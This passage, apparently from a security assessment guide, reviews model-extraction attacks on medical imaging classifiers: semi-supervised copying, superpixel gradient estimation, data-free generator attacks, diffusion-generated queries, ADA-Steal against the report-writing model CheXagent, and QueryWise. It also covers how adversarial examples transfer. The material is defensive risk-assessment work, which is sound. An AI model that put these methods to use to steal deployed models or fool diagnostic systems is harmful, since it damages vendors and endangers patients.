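Jagielski and colleagues tested this with MixMatch, a method published in 2019. For each unlabelled image, MixMatch makes altered copies, for example by flipping or shifting it, and averages the substitute's predictions for them. It then sharpens the average towards the likelier class and uses the result as a guessed label. If the substitute gives two copies of a scan a 60% and an 80% probability of being malignant, the average is 70%. A typical sharpening step squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives

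$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.84.$$

Finally, MixMatch blends random pairs of images, along with their labels, and trains the substitute on the blends.

The table compares MixMatch with ordinary training on the queried images alone. The figures are the copies' accuracy.

| Target | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (95.75% accurate) | Queried images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
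| | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |
| House numbers (97.36% accurate) | Queried images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |

For both targets, 250 queries with MixMatch produced a better copy than 4,000 without it. Of the techniques in this section, MixMatch most increases the threat from an attacker with a small query budget. In Oliynyk and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the MixMatch attack still had the highest fidelity of any attack on CIFAR-10 that used fewer than 10,000 queries.

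However, the conditions were very favourable because the unqueried images were the target's own training images and the target returned probabilities. A hospital's scans come from a different source than the vendor's training data, so the gain may not be as large.

Sharpening can also make the substitute worse at detecting rare diseases. If an early substitute gives a diseased scan a 30% probability of being malignant, sharpening lowers that to 16%, and the substitute then trains on a less accurate guess. When only 1% of scans show the disease, this could happen to most of the diseased scans. The attacker can use confirmed labels to check whether the substitute's detection rate falls when it trains on guessed labels.

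MixMatch is dated, and researchers have largely moved on to simpler methods such as FixMatch, which keeps a guessed label only when the model assigns it a high probability. Pretrained networks also provide part of the benefit without unlabelled images. Oliynyk and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and reached 82.31% accuracy with 1,000 hard-label queries to a similar CIFAR-10 target, about halfway between the table's two figures for 1,000 queries. A test attack should combine a pretrained network with a current semi-supervised method. QueryWise, which Raj and colleagues designed for medical images, also trains on unqueried scans.

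Semi-supervised learning also partly gets round restrictions on data. The agreement for MIMIC-CXR forbids sending its X-rays to an online service, but a researcher can train on them locally. The start-up in the inventory can train on 12,000 public images but submit only 8,000, so it can use at least 4,000 only as unqueried images.

### Getting more information from each image

*Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2024) presents an attack for someone who has few images but can make many queries. The attack submits slightly altered versions of each image to find which regions influence the target model's output.

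The quantity the attacker wants is the gradient, which measures how quickly the target's output changes as part of the image gets brighter. Measuring it separately for every pixel and colour of a 224-by-224 image would take $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ extra queries. Zhao and colleagues reduce that number by using superpixels, regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture:

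1. Software divides the image $x$ into superpixels.
2. The attacker adds a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ to one colour channel of superpixel $j$ and submits the altered image.
3. The change in the target's output $f$ gives an estimate of the gradient,
$$g_j \approx \frac{f(x+\varepsilon E_j)-f(x)}{\varepsilon},$$
where $E_j$ is 1 at the altered pixels and 0 everywhere else.
4. After repeating this for every superpixel and channel, the attacker sets the weaker estimates to zero, because they are mostly noise.
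5. The substitute trains to match both the target's answers and the remaining gradients.

Zhao and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in a superpixel attack on a diabetic retinopathy classifier. With 10,000 photographs, the attack made about 122,000 queries, or 12 per photograph, and produced a copy with 36.12% agreement. Knockoff Nets, a simpler method that queries each photograph once, reached 31.12% with the same photographs. Both copies were poor, but Knockoff Nets reached 39.56% with 20,000 photographs, using about a sixth of the queries that the superpixel attack made with 10,000. An attacker with spare images would therefore do better to submit them before making extra queries with the same ones.

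The hospital has 75,000 scans and no use for this method. At 12 queries each, the start-up's 600 labelled scans would take about 7,200 queries, more than its budget of 5,000. X-rays have one channel instead of the three in photographs, so they might need only about five queries each, or 3,000 in total, if the software finds a similar number of regions.

The main obstacle is the precision of the target's output. Zhao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.00001 and assumed that the target returned at least a confidence score, even in what they call the hard-label setting. A product that returns only "tuberculosis" or "no tuberculosis", or that rounds its score to a whole number, would almost always give the altered scan the same answer as the original. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.00001 is much smaller than one grey level in an 8-bit or 12-bit image, so saving the scan at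 either depth would erase it. An attacker could use larger changes, but the estimates would be less accurate.

The paper's results table also repeats many figures for two unrelated photograph collections. This suggests a copying error, so small differences in the table deserve little trust. An assessor can reasonably leave superpixels out of a first test unless the product both returns precise scores and allows free extra queries.

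### Adding the attacker's own labels

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* examines whether an attacker with relevant images gains anything from the target beyond labels it could get elsewhere. For an attacker who already has some labels, comparing a model trained with the target's answers to one trained without them tests this directly. The chip-design experiment in *The Dark Side* made this comparison.

Its results are in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Suppose a model gives two diseased scans scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy scans 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a diseased scan with a healthy one, and the diseased scan has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is useful for rare diseases because a model can't raise it by labelling every scan healthy.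 If 1% of scans show the disease, a model that does this is 99% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

The target model predicted which parts of a chip layout would have too much wiring. The researchers split 7,131 layouts of 74 circuits into four parts. They gave 40% to the target's developer, gave the attacker 40% without labels and another 10% with true labels, and kept the remaining 10% for testing.

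| Model | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 40% with true labels | 0.806 |
| Own-labels baseline | 10% with true labels | 0.765 |
| Copy | A different 40%, labelled by the target | 0.796 |
| Copy with the attacker's labels added | Both of the attacker's parts | 0.811 |

The attacker's gain from querying the target is the AUC of its best model with queries minus that of its best model without them, here $0.811 - 0.765 = 0.046$. An assessor should use this gain because it is what matters to someone deciding whether to attack. Comparing the copy only with the target exaggerates what the queries achieved. The copy's AUC was only 0.010 below the target's, but the own-labels baseline was only 0.041 below it without any queries.

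Even 0.046 may overstate the value of querying. The baseline trained on only 10% of the data, while the best copy also trained on the 40% without labels. The attacker could have used those layouts for semi-supervised learning without querying the target. *The Dark Side* reports single figures with no error ranges, so the best copy's small lead over the target may be due to chance.

Jagielski and colleagues separated the two effects in an image experiment. The target model had been trained on a billion Instagram images, and the attacker had photographs from ImageNet. The attacker obtained labels for 10% of these photographs, about 130,000, either from ImageNet or from the target. In some runs, the copy also learned from the other 90% by predicting how far each photograph had been rotated, which requires no labels. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose true label is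 among the model's five most likely classes.

| Source of labels | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images added |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's true labels | 83.50% | 85.10% |
| The target's probabilities | 84.81% | 86.17% |

The best copy scored 2.7 points higher than a baseline trained only on true labels. The target's answers added 1.1 of those points. The other 1.6 came from the unlabelled images, which the attacker could have used without any queries. An assessor who used only this baseline would therefore wrongly credit the attack with all 2.7 points.

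A fair baseline trained on the attacker's own labels therefore uses everything the attacker has except access to the target: its labelled scans, its unlabelled scans and the best public pretrained network. Its training settings also need to be tuned as carefully as the copy's. If the attacker is a hospital, the labels should include any it could easily extract from its radiology reports.

Combining the two sources of labels can go wrong if the labels mean different things. A target product for tuberculosis scores how suspicious an X-ray looks, while a hospital may label a patient positive only after a laboratory test. A patient with scarring from an old infection would then be positive according to the target and negative according to the hospital. If the attacker pools the labels, the few hundred true ones may have little influence beside thousands of the target's outputs. An assessor can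 give the true labels more weight in training, or train on the target's outputs first and the true labels afterwards, and keep whichever version does best on the validation scans.

### Starting from a pretrained network

*Knockoff Nets* already started its copies from ImageNet weights in 2018, but it used 60,000 queries that returned probabilities. By 2024, researchers were testing much larger pretrained networks with 5,000 hard-label queries. These networks are foundation models, which learn general visual features from millions of images so that a developer can adapt them to a new task with little data.

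Both the attacker and the target's owner can use foundation models. Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, compared targets built on foundation models with targets built on ResNets, an older family of image networks. The attacker submitted 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, saw only hard labels, and adapted a large foundation model, ViT-L/16, by training its last layer. On CIFAR-10, the copy agreed with a ViT-L/16 target on 94.28% of test images but with a ResNet-18 target on only 73.20%.

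Raj and Varma attribute this to the two sides starting from the same public network. If the developer also trained only its last layer, the attacker can download all the other layers and has to copy only that one, which is easy.

The difference nearly disappeared when developers had trained all the layers of their targets.

| CIFAR-10 target | Layers the developer trained | Target's accuracy | Fidelity of the copy |
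|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Last only | 80.74% | 73.20% |
| ViT-B/16, a smaller foundation model | Last only | 94.12% | 91.10% |
| ResNet-18 | All | 96.54% | 90.89% |
| ViT-B/16 | All | 98.33% | 91.06% |

Accuracy probably explains part of the original difference. The ResNet-18 that was hard to copy misclassified almost a fifth of the test images, and a copy rarely reproduces a target's mistakes. On two harder tasks, recognising 67 kinds of indoor scene and 256 kinds of object, foundation-model targets remained easier to copy even when the developer had trained every layer. On the indoor scenes, fidelity was 53.96% for ViT-B/16 and 41.27% for ResNet-18.

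The copy's fidelity also depends on which network the attacker uses. When the target was the ResNet-18 with only its last layer trained, an attacker using the foundation model CLIP produced a copy with 77.12% fidelity, compared with 64.53% using a ResNet-34. On the harder tasks, though, the ResNet-34 sometimes matched the foundation models against small targets. An assessor should try several public networks and keep the one that scores best on the validation scans.

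Raj and Varma used no medical images. Most of CIFAR-10's ten classes also appear in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet already has suitable features for them, but it wasn't trained on ultrasound scans. The medical products most similar to the vulnerable targets are those whose developers took a public medical foundation model and trained only the last layer. An outside assessor can ask the vendor whether it built its product this way.

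Oliynyk and colleagues trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 targets, varying the architecture, starting weights, images, query budget and selection method. Their results help to rank the attacker's choices by their effect. The first row of the table uses conditions like those a medical attacker would face. The attacker sends 5,000 randomly selected photographs from the problem domain, receives only hard labels, and trains a ResNet-18 substitute that starts from ImageNet weights. The target is a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with 93.61% accuracy. Each row below the first changes one condition.

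| Change | Fidelity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.24% | |
| 1,000 queries | 71.49% | −10.75 |
| 20,000 queries | 87.52% | +5.28 |
| Original data | 88.54% | +6.30 |
| Query selection | 83.03% | +0.79 |
| A pretrained target with 97.14% accuracy | 84.06% | +1.82 |

Knowing the target's architecture matters less than earlier work suggested. With 1,000 original images, a ResNet-18 copied the ResNet-34 target better than another ResNet-34 did, with 82.50% fidelity against 78.74%. With 45,000 images, the two were almost equal. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend choosing an architecture to suit the attacker's data, since a smaller network often works better with a small dataset. They also found that attacks with synthetic images don't need the millions of queries that earlier papers used.

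Earlier work paid too little attention to the target's accuracy, to problem-domain data and to how the attacker and the target's owner trained their models. With 5,000 original images, a small network trained from scratch reached 73.64% fidelity, about 15 points below the pretrained ResNet-18. The two networks also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

Extra queries can partly make up for using images from a different source than the model's training data. Fidelity with problem-domain photographs was 11 points lower than with original data at 1,000 queries, 6 points lower at 5,000 and 4 at 45,000. A hospital with a large archive from its own patients may therefore be nearly as dangerous as one that supplied the vendor's training images. These results come from small photographs with balanced classes, so the ranking of the factors is more likely to carry over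 to medicine than the size of each effect.

### Test attacks for the hospital and the start-up

For the two attackers in the inventory, the evidence supports different tests.

| Choice | Hospital | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | The best of several public networks, including medical ones | The same |
| Queries | New patients' scans as they arrive. If the product accepts old files, also try ranking the archive with a first model | Public images at random, and a second run with k-center |
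| Unqueried images | The remaining 50,000 scans | At least 7,000 public images that it may train on |
| Superpixel queries | No | Only if the product returns precise scores |
| True labels | Mainly for validation and testing | For training, validation and testing |
| Own-labels baseline | The 300 labels, any labels from reports, and all 75,000 scans | The 600 labels and all the images it may train on |

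If there is time for only one test per attacker, it should combine a pretrained network, random queries and semi-supervised learning. Without semi-supervised learning, the test could seriously understate the risk from an attacker with many scans and few queries. Choosing queries with k-center instead of at random would probably make little difference.

### What a reconnaissance attacker needs

The tests above suit theft, where the attacker wants a model that is accurate on its own patients. An attacker preparing adversarial examples needs a substitute that is fooled by the same altered scans as the target model. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, describe financial motives for such attacks, such as getting an insurer to pay for treatment or making a drug look effective in a trial.

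One study tested how well adversarial examples transfer between medical classifiers that detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, diseases on chest X-rays, and breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in tissue images. The attacker never queried the target. It trained a substitute on its own labelled images, altered images to fool the substitute, and then used them against the target. The researchers chose the size of the alterations to make them transfer as well as possible while remaining hard to see.

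Adversarial examples could transfer far better between two models when both had started from ImageNet weights, even if their architectures differed. The effect was larger for tasks where pretraining had improved performance more. Transfer was considerably worse when the models had trained on different data, and worse still if their architectures also differed. An attacker who wants adversarial examples to transfer may therefore find a public dataset that the vendor used for training more useful than a larger archive from another hospital, though one who wants to steal the model would often prefer the archive.

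High fidelity on ordinary scans doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer. Jagielski and colleagues made several copies of a clothing classifier using the same training data. The copies agreed with the target on about 93% of ordinary test images but only 65% to 74% of adversarial ones. When Oliynyk and colleagues made adversarial examples with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes a classifier's prediction, at most 16% of them transferred to the target. They suspect the alterations were too small.

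An assessor concerned about reconnaissance should therefore directly measure how well adversarial examples transfer to the product, and state the largest image alteration allowed. The comparison should include a substitute trained without any queries, which is this attacker's version of the own-labels baseline. If adversarial examples from that substitute already fool the product, limiting queries won't stop the attack. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers keep their design details private and avoid relying entirely on standard pretrained networks and public datasets.

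## What attackers can do without medical images

An attacker without medical images can still query a classifier with synthetic images or everyday photographs. Researchers often cite medicine as a reason to study such attacks. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) argues that the most valuable models are often those whose training data is hardest to match. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) gives medical imaging as an example of a field with no suitable public images.

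An outsider attacking a chest X-ray classifier can download thousands of public scans, and then has data from the problem domain, as a start-up does. A data-free attack makes sense only if public scans are scarce, as with ultrasound, or if their terms forbid sending them to an online service and the outsider respects those terms. Even then, the attack is possible only if the product allows enough queries.

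### How a generator replaces the missing images

Truong and colleagues trained two networks together: a substitute model, and a generator that turns random numbers into images. Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. The generator makes a batch of images, and the attacker submits them to the target.
2. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its next images will cause more disagreement between the target and the substitute.
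3. The generator makes new images, and the attacker submits those too.
4. The substitute trains to match the target's answers.

The two networks therefore have opposite goals. If $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ the substitute, $G$ the generator, $z$ the random numbers and $L$ a measure of disagreement, the attack tries to solve

$$\min_{\hat f}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[L\big(f(G(z)),\,\hat f(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

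The images don't have to look like anything. They only have to expose differences between the two models.

The second step takes many extra queries because the attacker has to estimate the target's gradient, as in the superpixel attack. Truong and colleagues estimated it by altering each image slightly in $m$ random directions. They trained the generator once and the substitute five times per round, so the share of queries that trained the substitute was $5/(5+m+1)$, or 71% with one direction and 31% with ten. Using one direction gives a rougher estimate, but the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier still reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries, compared with 20 million with ten directions.

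With 20 million queries, a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the target. With 2 million queries, a copy of a house-number classifier reached 95.2%, compared with 96.2% for the target. These counts exclude any queries used to find good training settings.

The attack needs many queries partly because the generator and the substitute both start untrained, which makes the first queries little more than noise. The most useful images also change as the substitute improves, so the generator has to keep learning to make new ones.

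At one query per second, 20 million queries would take 231 days. At 30 cents per scan, qXR's price in India, they would cost $6 million. The break-even price calculated earlier was only about a hundredth of a cent per query.

### Why scans are harder than small photographs

A greyscale X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than a million values, compared with $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the generator has far more to learn.

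Estimating the gradient also becomes harder. In $d$ dimensions, the average alignment between a random direction and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. The alignment is 0.014 for the photograph and 0.0008 for the X-ray, or about 0.004 if the classifier first shrinks X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels.

There is little experimental evidence on larger images. Thesia and Suthar ran the generator attack with hard labels on two sets of photographs with ten classes each. After 2,000 queries, the copy's fidelity was 25.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 12.4% on STL-10, whose photographs are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels. Guessing would give about 10%. After 100,000 queries, fidelity was 85.2% and 79.4%, which suggests that larger images mainly delay the attack. These results need caution, because the same attack was much weaker in a 2025 replication by other researchers,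 reaching only 59.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries.

A medical classifier may also give the same hard label to almost every meaningless image. If a cancer classifier labels them all "not malignant", the attacker learns nothing about what malignant scans look like. Some attacks reward the generator for producing every class equally often, but they use the substitute to classify the images, and it can't recognise a class that was missing from its training data.

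Very simple tasks are an exception. Truong and colleagues copied the house-number classifier to 84% accuracy using only random noise.

### How far the cost has fallen

In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) used the substitute's gradients, which an attacker can calculate without queries, instead of estimating the target's. Their attack took 8 million hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 4 billion for an earlier hard-label method. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes another way to save queries, by generating images near the boundaries between classes and reusing them in training.

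DisGUIDE, a 2023 attack, trains two substitutes and trains the generator to produce images on which they disagree. When the substitutes give different labels, at least one must differ from the target, so it is worth querying the target with that image.

In these attacks, the substitute's accuracy rises and falls as the generator changes. In one DisGUIDE run, the substitute was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real images can't measure this accuracy, so they don't know when to stop or which version to keep. A few dozen labelled scans would help, but the attack would then no longer be data-free.

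Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, reduced these swings with an attack called MetaDFME, published in September 2025. In each round they make a temporary copy of the generator, train it for two steps and use it to create the queries. They then move the original generator's weights $\theta$ only part of the way towards the temporary copy's weights $\hat\theta$:

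$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\hat\theta - \theta).$$

The generator therefore changes more gradually, and the substitute has less to relearn. The table gives accuracy with hard labels.

| Target's task | Queries | Target | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.2 million | 95.06% | 79.96% | 90.26% |
| House numbers | 2 million | 96.48% | 95.40% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 95.55% | 81.82% | 85.24% |
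| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 10 million | 77.28% | 50.21% | 56.42% |

On CIFAR-10, MetaDFME reached about 75% accuracy with 2 million queries. That is still as many images as a busy X-ray unit produces in 80 years, and sending them at one per second would take 23 days without a break. All four datasets contain only tiny images, and Nguyen and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

Their replication of the attack by Truong and colleagues produced the 59.09% quoted above, far below the original 88.1%. This may be because they didn't match the brightness range of the target's images to the generator's. They point out that a real attacker would rarely know the target's range.

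### Queries made with public image generators

An attacker can avoid training a generator by using one that already makes realistic images. Hondru and Ionescu (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*. They used public generators to make images of each class, submitted a limited number to the target, and guessed labels for the rest from the most similar images the target had labelled.

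Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, cut the number of queries much further. They generated 200,000 images per dataset with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "a photo of a church". They trained the substitute on these images, using the class named in each prompt as the label, and then queried the target with a small selection of them.

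| Target's task | Hard-label queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 81.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.89% | 60.51% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes, 256 by 256 pixels) | 1,000 | 92.26% | 69.97% |

With no queries, the substitute was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% on CIFAR-100. These figures are an outsider's own-labels baseline, since anyone can write the prompts. The 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 added less than one percentage point, and the 150,000 on CIFAR-100 added 15. When the CIFAR-10 target returned probabilities, 5,000 queries raised accuracy to 88.8%.

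Applied to medicine, this result suggests that querying the target helps the outsider most when the generator draws realistic chest X-rays but the word "tuberculosis" in the prompt has no effect on them. The target could then sort the pictures into those that look diseased and those that don't. Querying helps little if the generator reliably draws the disease named in the prompt, because the outsider can then train a fairly good classifier without the target. It also helps little if the pictures don't resemble scans, because the target's answers then teach the outsider little about real patients.

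*DiMEx* also uses Stable Diffusion, searching for pictures that make the target uncertain. It reports 41.5% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 hard-label queries and 83.1% with 100,000. But the search calculates uncertainty from the target's probabilities, which hard labels don't include, so it is unclear how the hard-label version works.

#### A test on skin cancer

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, tested a classifier that detected melanoma, a skin cancer, in images with 92.3% accuracy. They generated 500 images per class with a version of Stable Diffusion and kept those that the classifier assigned to the intended class. They then added increasing amounts of noise until its classification changed, which produced another 5,000 images per class, many of them near the boundary between the classes.

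| Images used to train the copy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 90.7% |
| Generated pictures and their noisy versions | 90.1% |
| Generated pictures only | 81.6% |
| Random noise | 82.3% |

The 90.1% is weak evidence that the generator can draw melanoma or that the attack would work at full resolution. The bottom two rows show that the generated pictures on their own were no better than random noise. Every image had also been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size a simple rule, perhaps based on how dark the image is, may be enough to classify most of them. The attack used at least 11,000 queries, because the target had to label each picture and each noisy version, while an outsider with a trial account might have 100.

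#### Checking whether a generator knows the disease

Skin cancer suits a public image generator because the internet has many captioned photographs of moles. Gallbladder ultrasound scans are rarer online, and their captions are unlikely to include biopsy results. A radiologist can judge whether generated scans look realistic, but a realistic scan may not show the disease named in the prompt.

An assessor can test this without querying the product:

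1. Generate a few hundred pictures with the disease and a few hundred without it.
2. Train a classifier on them, using the prompts as labels.
3. Measure its AUC on real scans with confirmed diagnoses.

An AUC near 0.5 means the pictures carry little usable information about the disease, while a high AUC means the outsider has a good baseline before making any queries.

The assessor should also look for published generators trained on the relevant type of scan. An outsider who downloads one benefits from medical images without having any, and may then pose a risk closer to that of an attacker with another hospital's scans. The assessor should record the date of the search, because anyone could release such a generator later.

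### Copying a model that writes X-ray reports

Some medical products write a report instead of returning a class. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents ADA-Steal, an attack that copied one of these, CheXagent, with only 1,500 queries and no X-rays. CheXagent has about 8 billion weights and describes chest X-rays.

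When they sent CheXagent ordinary photographs from CIFAR-100, it wrote short, repetitive reports that rarely mentioned disease. ADA-Steal makes the reports more varied:

1. The attacker submits 500 photographs and trains a substitute on the reports.
2. A separate language model, Zephyr-7B, writes descriptions of normal and abnormal chest X-rays. It sees no images.
3. The attacker combines these descriptions into new reports, 80% of them abnormal, and pairs them with the photographs.
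4. The attacker slightly alters each photograph so that the substitute becomes more likely to write the new report. This is the usual method for making adversarial examples.
5. The attacker submits the altered photographs to the target and trains the substitute on its answers.

The attacker repeats the process until the budget runs out. In one example, CheXagent's output for an altered photograph of a mushroom described an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The attacker uses the made-up reports only to guide the alterations, and trains the substitute on the target's output.

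Shen and colleagues tried two substitutes: IDEFICS, a general model for images and text with 9 billion weights, and a version of CheXagent with its medically trained language model replaced by an ordinary one. The second seems to have kept the part of CheXagent that learned to interpret X-rays, so IDEFICS is the better test of what an outsider could do. The baseline attack, Knockoff Nets, queried the target with unaltered photographs.

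The test data were 3,858 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which had also supplied training data for CheXagent, and 590 from IU X-Ray, a smaller public collection. Three scores compare each report with a radiologist's:

- ROUGE-L measures how many words the two reports share in the same order.
- BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words.
- The RadGraph score compares the findings, the body parts and the links between them.

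Each cell below gives ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph in that order.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, the target | 26.5 / 53.0 / 20.7 | 32.2 / 58.7 / 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 14.6 / 8.0 / 0.7 | 14.1 / 11.2 / 0.3 |
| IDEFICS with Knockoff Nets | 20.2 / 45.3 / 12.5 | 22.9 / 48.1 / 14.0 |
| IDEFICS with ADA-Steal | 23.2 / 49.0 / 15.6 | 29.8 / 52.9 / 19.4 |
| Modified CheXagent before the attack | 10.5 / 0.0 / 0.6 | 6.6 / 0.0 / 0.5 |
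| Modified CheXagent with Knockoff Nets | 23.2 / 43.7 / 16.3 | 26.1 / 48.3 / 22.0 |
| Modified CheXagent with ADA-Steal | 24.7 / 44.5 / 18.7 | 26.6 / 52.5 / 25.8 |

On RadGraph, the IDEFICS copy made with ADA-Steal scored about three-quarters as high as the target on both datasets. Querying with unaltered photographs accounted for most of the improvement, raising the copy's MIMIC-CXR score from 0.7 to 12.5. Random noise gave a score of zero.

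Shen and colleagues also started the attack from real MIMIC-CXR X-rays, expecting this to show the best an attacker could do. With the same small alterations, the RadGraph score on MIMIC-CXR was 7.9 when they started from X-rays and 14.1 when they started from photographs. They attribute the lower score to the alterations distorting the X-rays. The comparison doesn't show that photographs are better queries, because it left out unaltered X-rays. It also left out a copy of IDEFICS trained on radiologists' reports from a public collection, which would show how much an attacker gains from querying the target.

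#### Why a report reveals more than a label

A hard label from a two-class product carries at most one bit of information. A report that states whether each of ten findings is present could carry up to ten bits, and more if it also gives their size and position. The report also gives the substitute model an example of how radiologists describe what they see. In practice, reports on photographs carry much less information because the target produces similar reports for most of them, so ADA-Steal tries to make the reports more varied.

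The attacker also starts with a model that can already write English and describe pictures, so the result for 1,500 reports doesn't mean 1,500 labels would be enough to copy a classifier. In *Knockoff Nets*, 60,000 photographs weren't enough to match the retinopathy classifier.

#### What similarity scores miss

A report can resemble the radiologist's wording and still be dangerously wrong. Suppose the radiologist writes "there is a small left pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). The table shows how two possible answers score on the version of ROUGE-L that weighs missing and extra words equally.

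| Generated sentence | Clinically correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| There is no left pneumothorax | No | 73 |
| Small pneumothorax on the left | Yes | 36 |

The RadGraph score is closer to what matters clinically, but it gives a missed pneumothorax no more weight than a missed minor finding. If most patients are healthy, a copy can also score well on average by writing the same normal report for every patient.

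Another experiment in the paper shows that the wording scores can be misleading. When the target was Med-Flamingo, a weaker medical model, the ADA-Steal copy scored higher than the target on ROUGE-L (17.2 vs. 12.8) but lower on RadGraph (1.2 vs. 2.7).

CheXagent itself scored only 20.7 and 26.1 out of 100 on RadGraph, so even a copy that matched those scores might not be safe to use. To judge a stolen report-writing model, an assessor should have radiologists count the important findings it misses or invents. The scores in the table also measure agreement with radiologists, so they indicate accuracy rather than how closely a copy matches CheXagent.

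### When an assessor may leave this attacker out

For most hospital classifiers, an assessor can leave out outside attackers who have no medical images. These products rarely let strangers make thousands of queries, and a customer who can make that many usually has scans as well. The assessment should still record why these attackers were left out, because a new web interface or a newly published image generator could change that decision.

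| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| Only hospitals can query the product, and each installation handles their own patients' scans | Leave the outsider out |
| Outsiders can make about 100 queries, and the generator check gives an AUC near 0.5 | Leave the outsider out |
| Suitable public scans exist and outsiders can submit them | Test with those scans instead of a data-free attack |
| Outsiders can make thousands of queries, and a generator draws realistic scans | Test with generated images, and report the zero-query baseline |
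| The product writes reports and accepts any image from anyone with an account | Include the outsider, and test with photographs |
| The product runs on the outsider's own device with no query limit | Include the outsider, but first check whether they can copy the weights file |

These decisions concern theft, but an outsider who wants to fool the classifier may manage with a much worse copy. Shi and colleagues used 150,000 queries to make adversarial examples that fooled their CIFAR-10 target 70.79% of the time. The success rate peaked early in training on generated images, before the substitute reached its best accuracy. If someone could profit from altered scans, the assessor should test adversarial examples from a substitute trained only on generated images, even if outsiders cannot query the product.

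## Running and judging a test: a gallbladder ultrasound classifier

For attackers who do have medical images, the closest published test is QueryWise, which Raj and colleagues presented in 2024 at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. They used it to copy two ultrasound classifiers. One sorts gallbladder images into normal, benign and malignant, and the other sorts lung images into COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy. They conclude that medical classifiers sold as online services are not safe from theft. An assessor can treat the paper as a finished risk assessment and check whether its figures support this conclusion.

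### The attacker in the study

The gallbladder target is RadFormer, a network whose developers published its weights. Raj and colleagues ran it on their own computers but treated it as a closed product. Under the limits described earlier, their attacker sees only hard labels, can make 5,000 queries (500 of them for validation), and has public, unlabelled scans but none of the target's training images. The attacker doesn't know the target's training settings but can start from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

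The gallbladder images are 15,800 frames from 64 ultrasound videos. The attacker submits 5,000 of them and uses the other 10,800 as unlabelled training data. For the lung classifier, the attacker has 13,032 images from the public COVIDx-US collection.

One of the conference's reviewers objected that 5,000 queries is a lot for medical imaging, where many datasets are smaller. Raj and colleagues replied that attacks on photograph classifiers can need millions of queries, and that unlabelled scans are easier to collect than labelled ones. Whether 5,000 is a lot depends on what the product accepts. An attacker would need scans from 5,000 patients if it takes one image per patient, but only about three minutes of video at 29 frames per second if it takes single frames.

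### The anchor, the student and the teacher

QueryWise adds a second stage to ordinary extraction and uses three networks. The anchor is an ordinary substitute model, trained only on the queried images and the target's labels and then frozen. The student, which becomes the final copy, starts from ImageNet weights and trains on both queried and unqueried images. The teacher starts as a duplicate of the anchor, and its weights then move slowly toward the student's.

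The anchor is useful because it gives probabilities where the target gave only a label.

For a queried image, let $y$ be the target's label, and let $p_s$ and $p_a$ be the student's and the anchor's probabilities. The student's loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{queried}} = (1-\alpha)\big[-\ln p_s(y)\big] + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s^{(\tau)},\,p_a^{(\tau)}\big).$$

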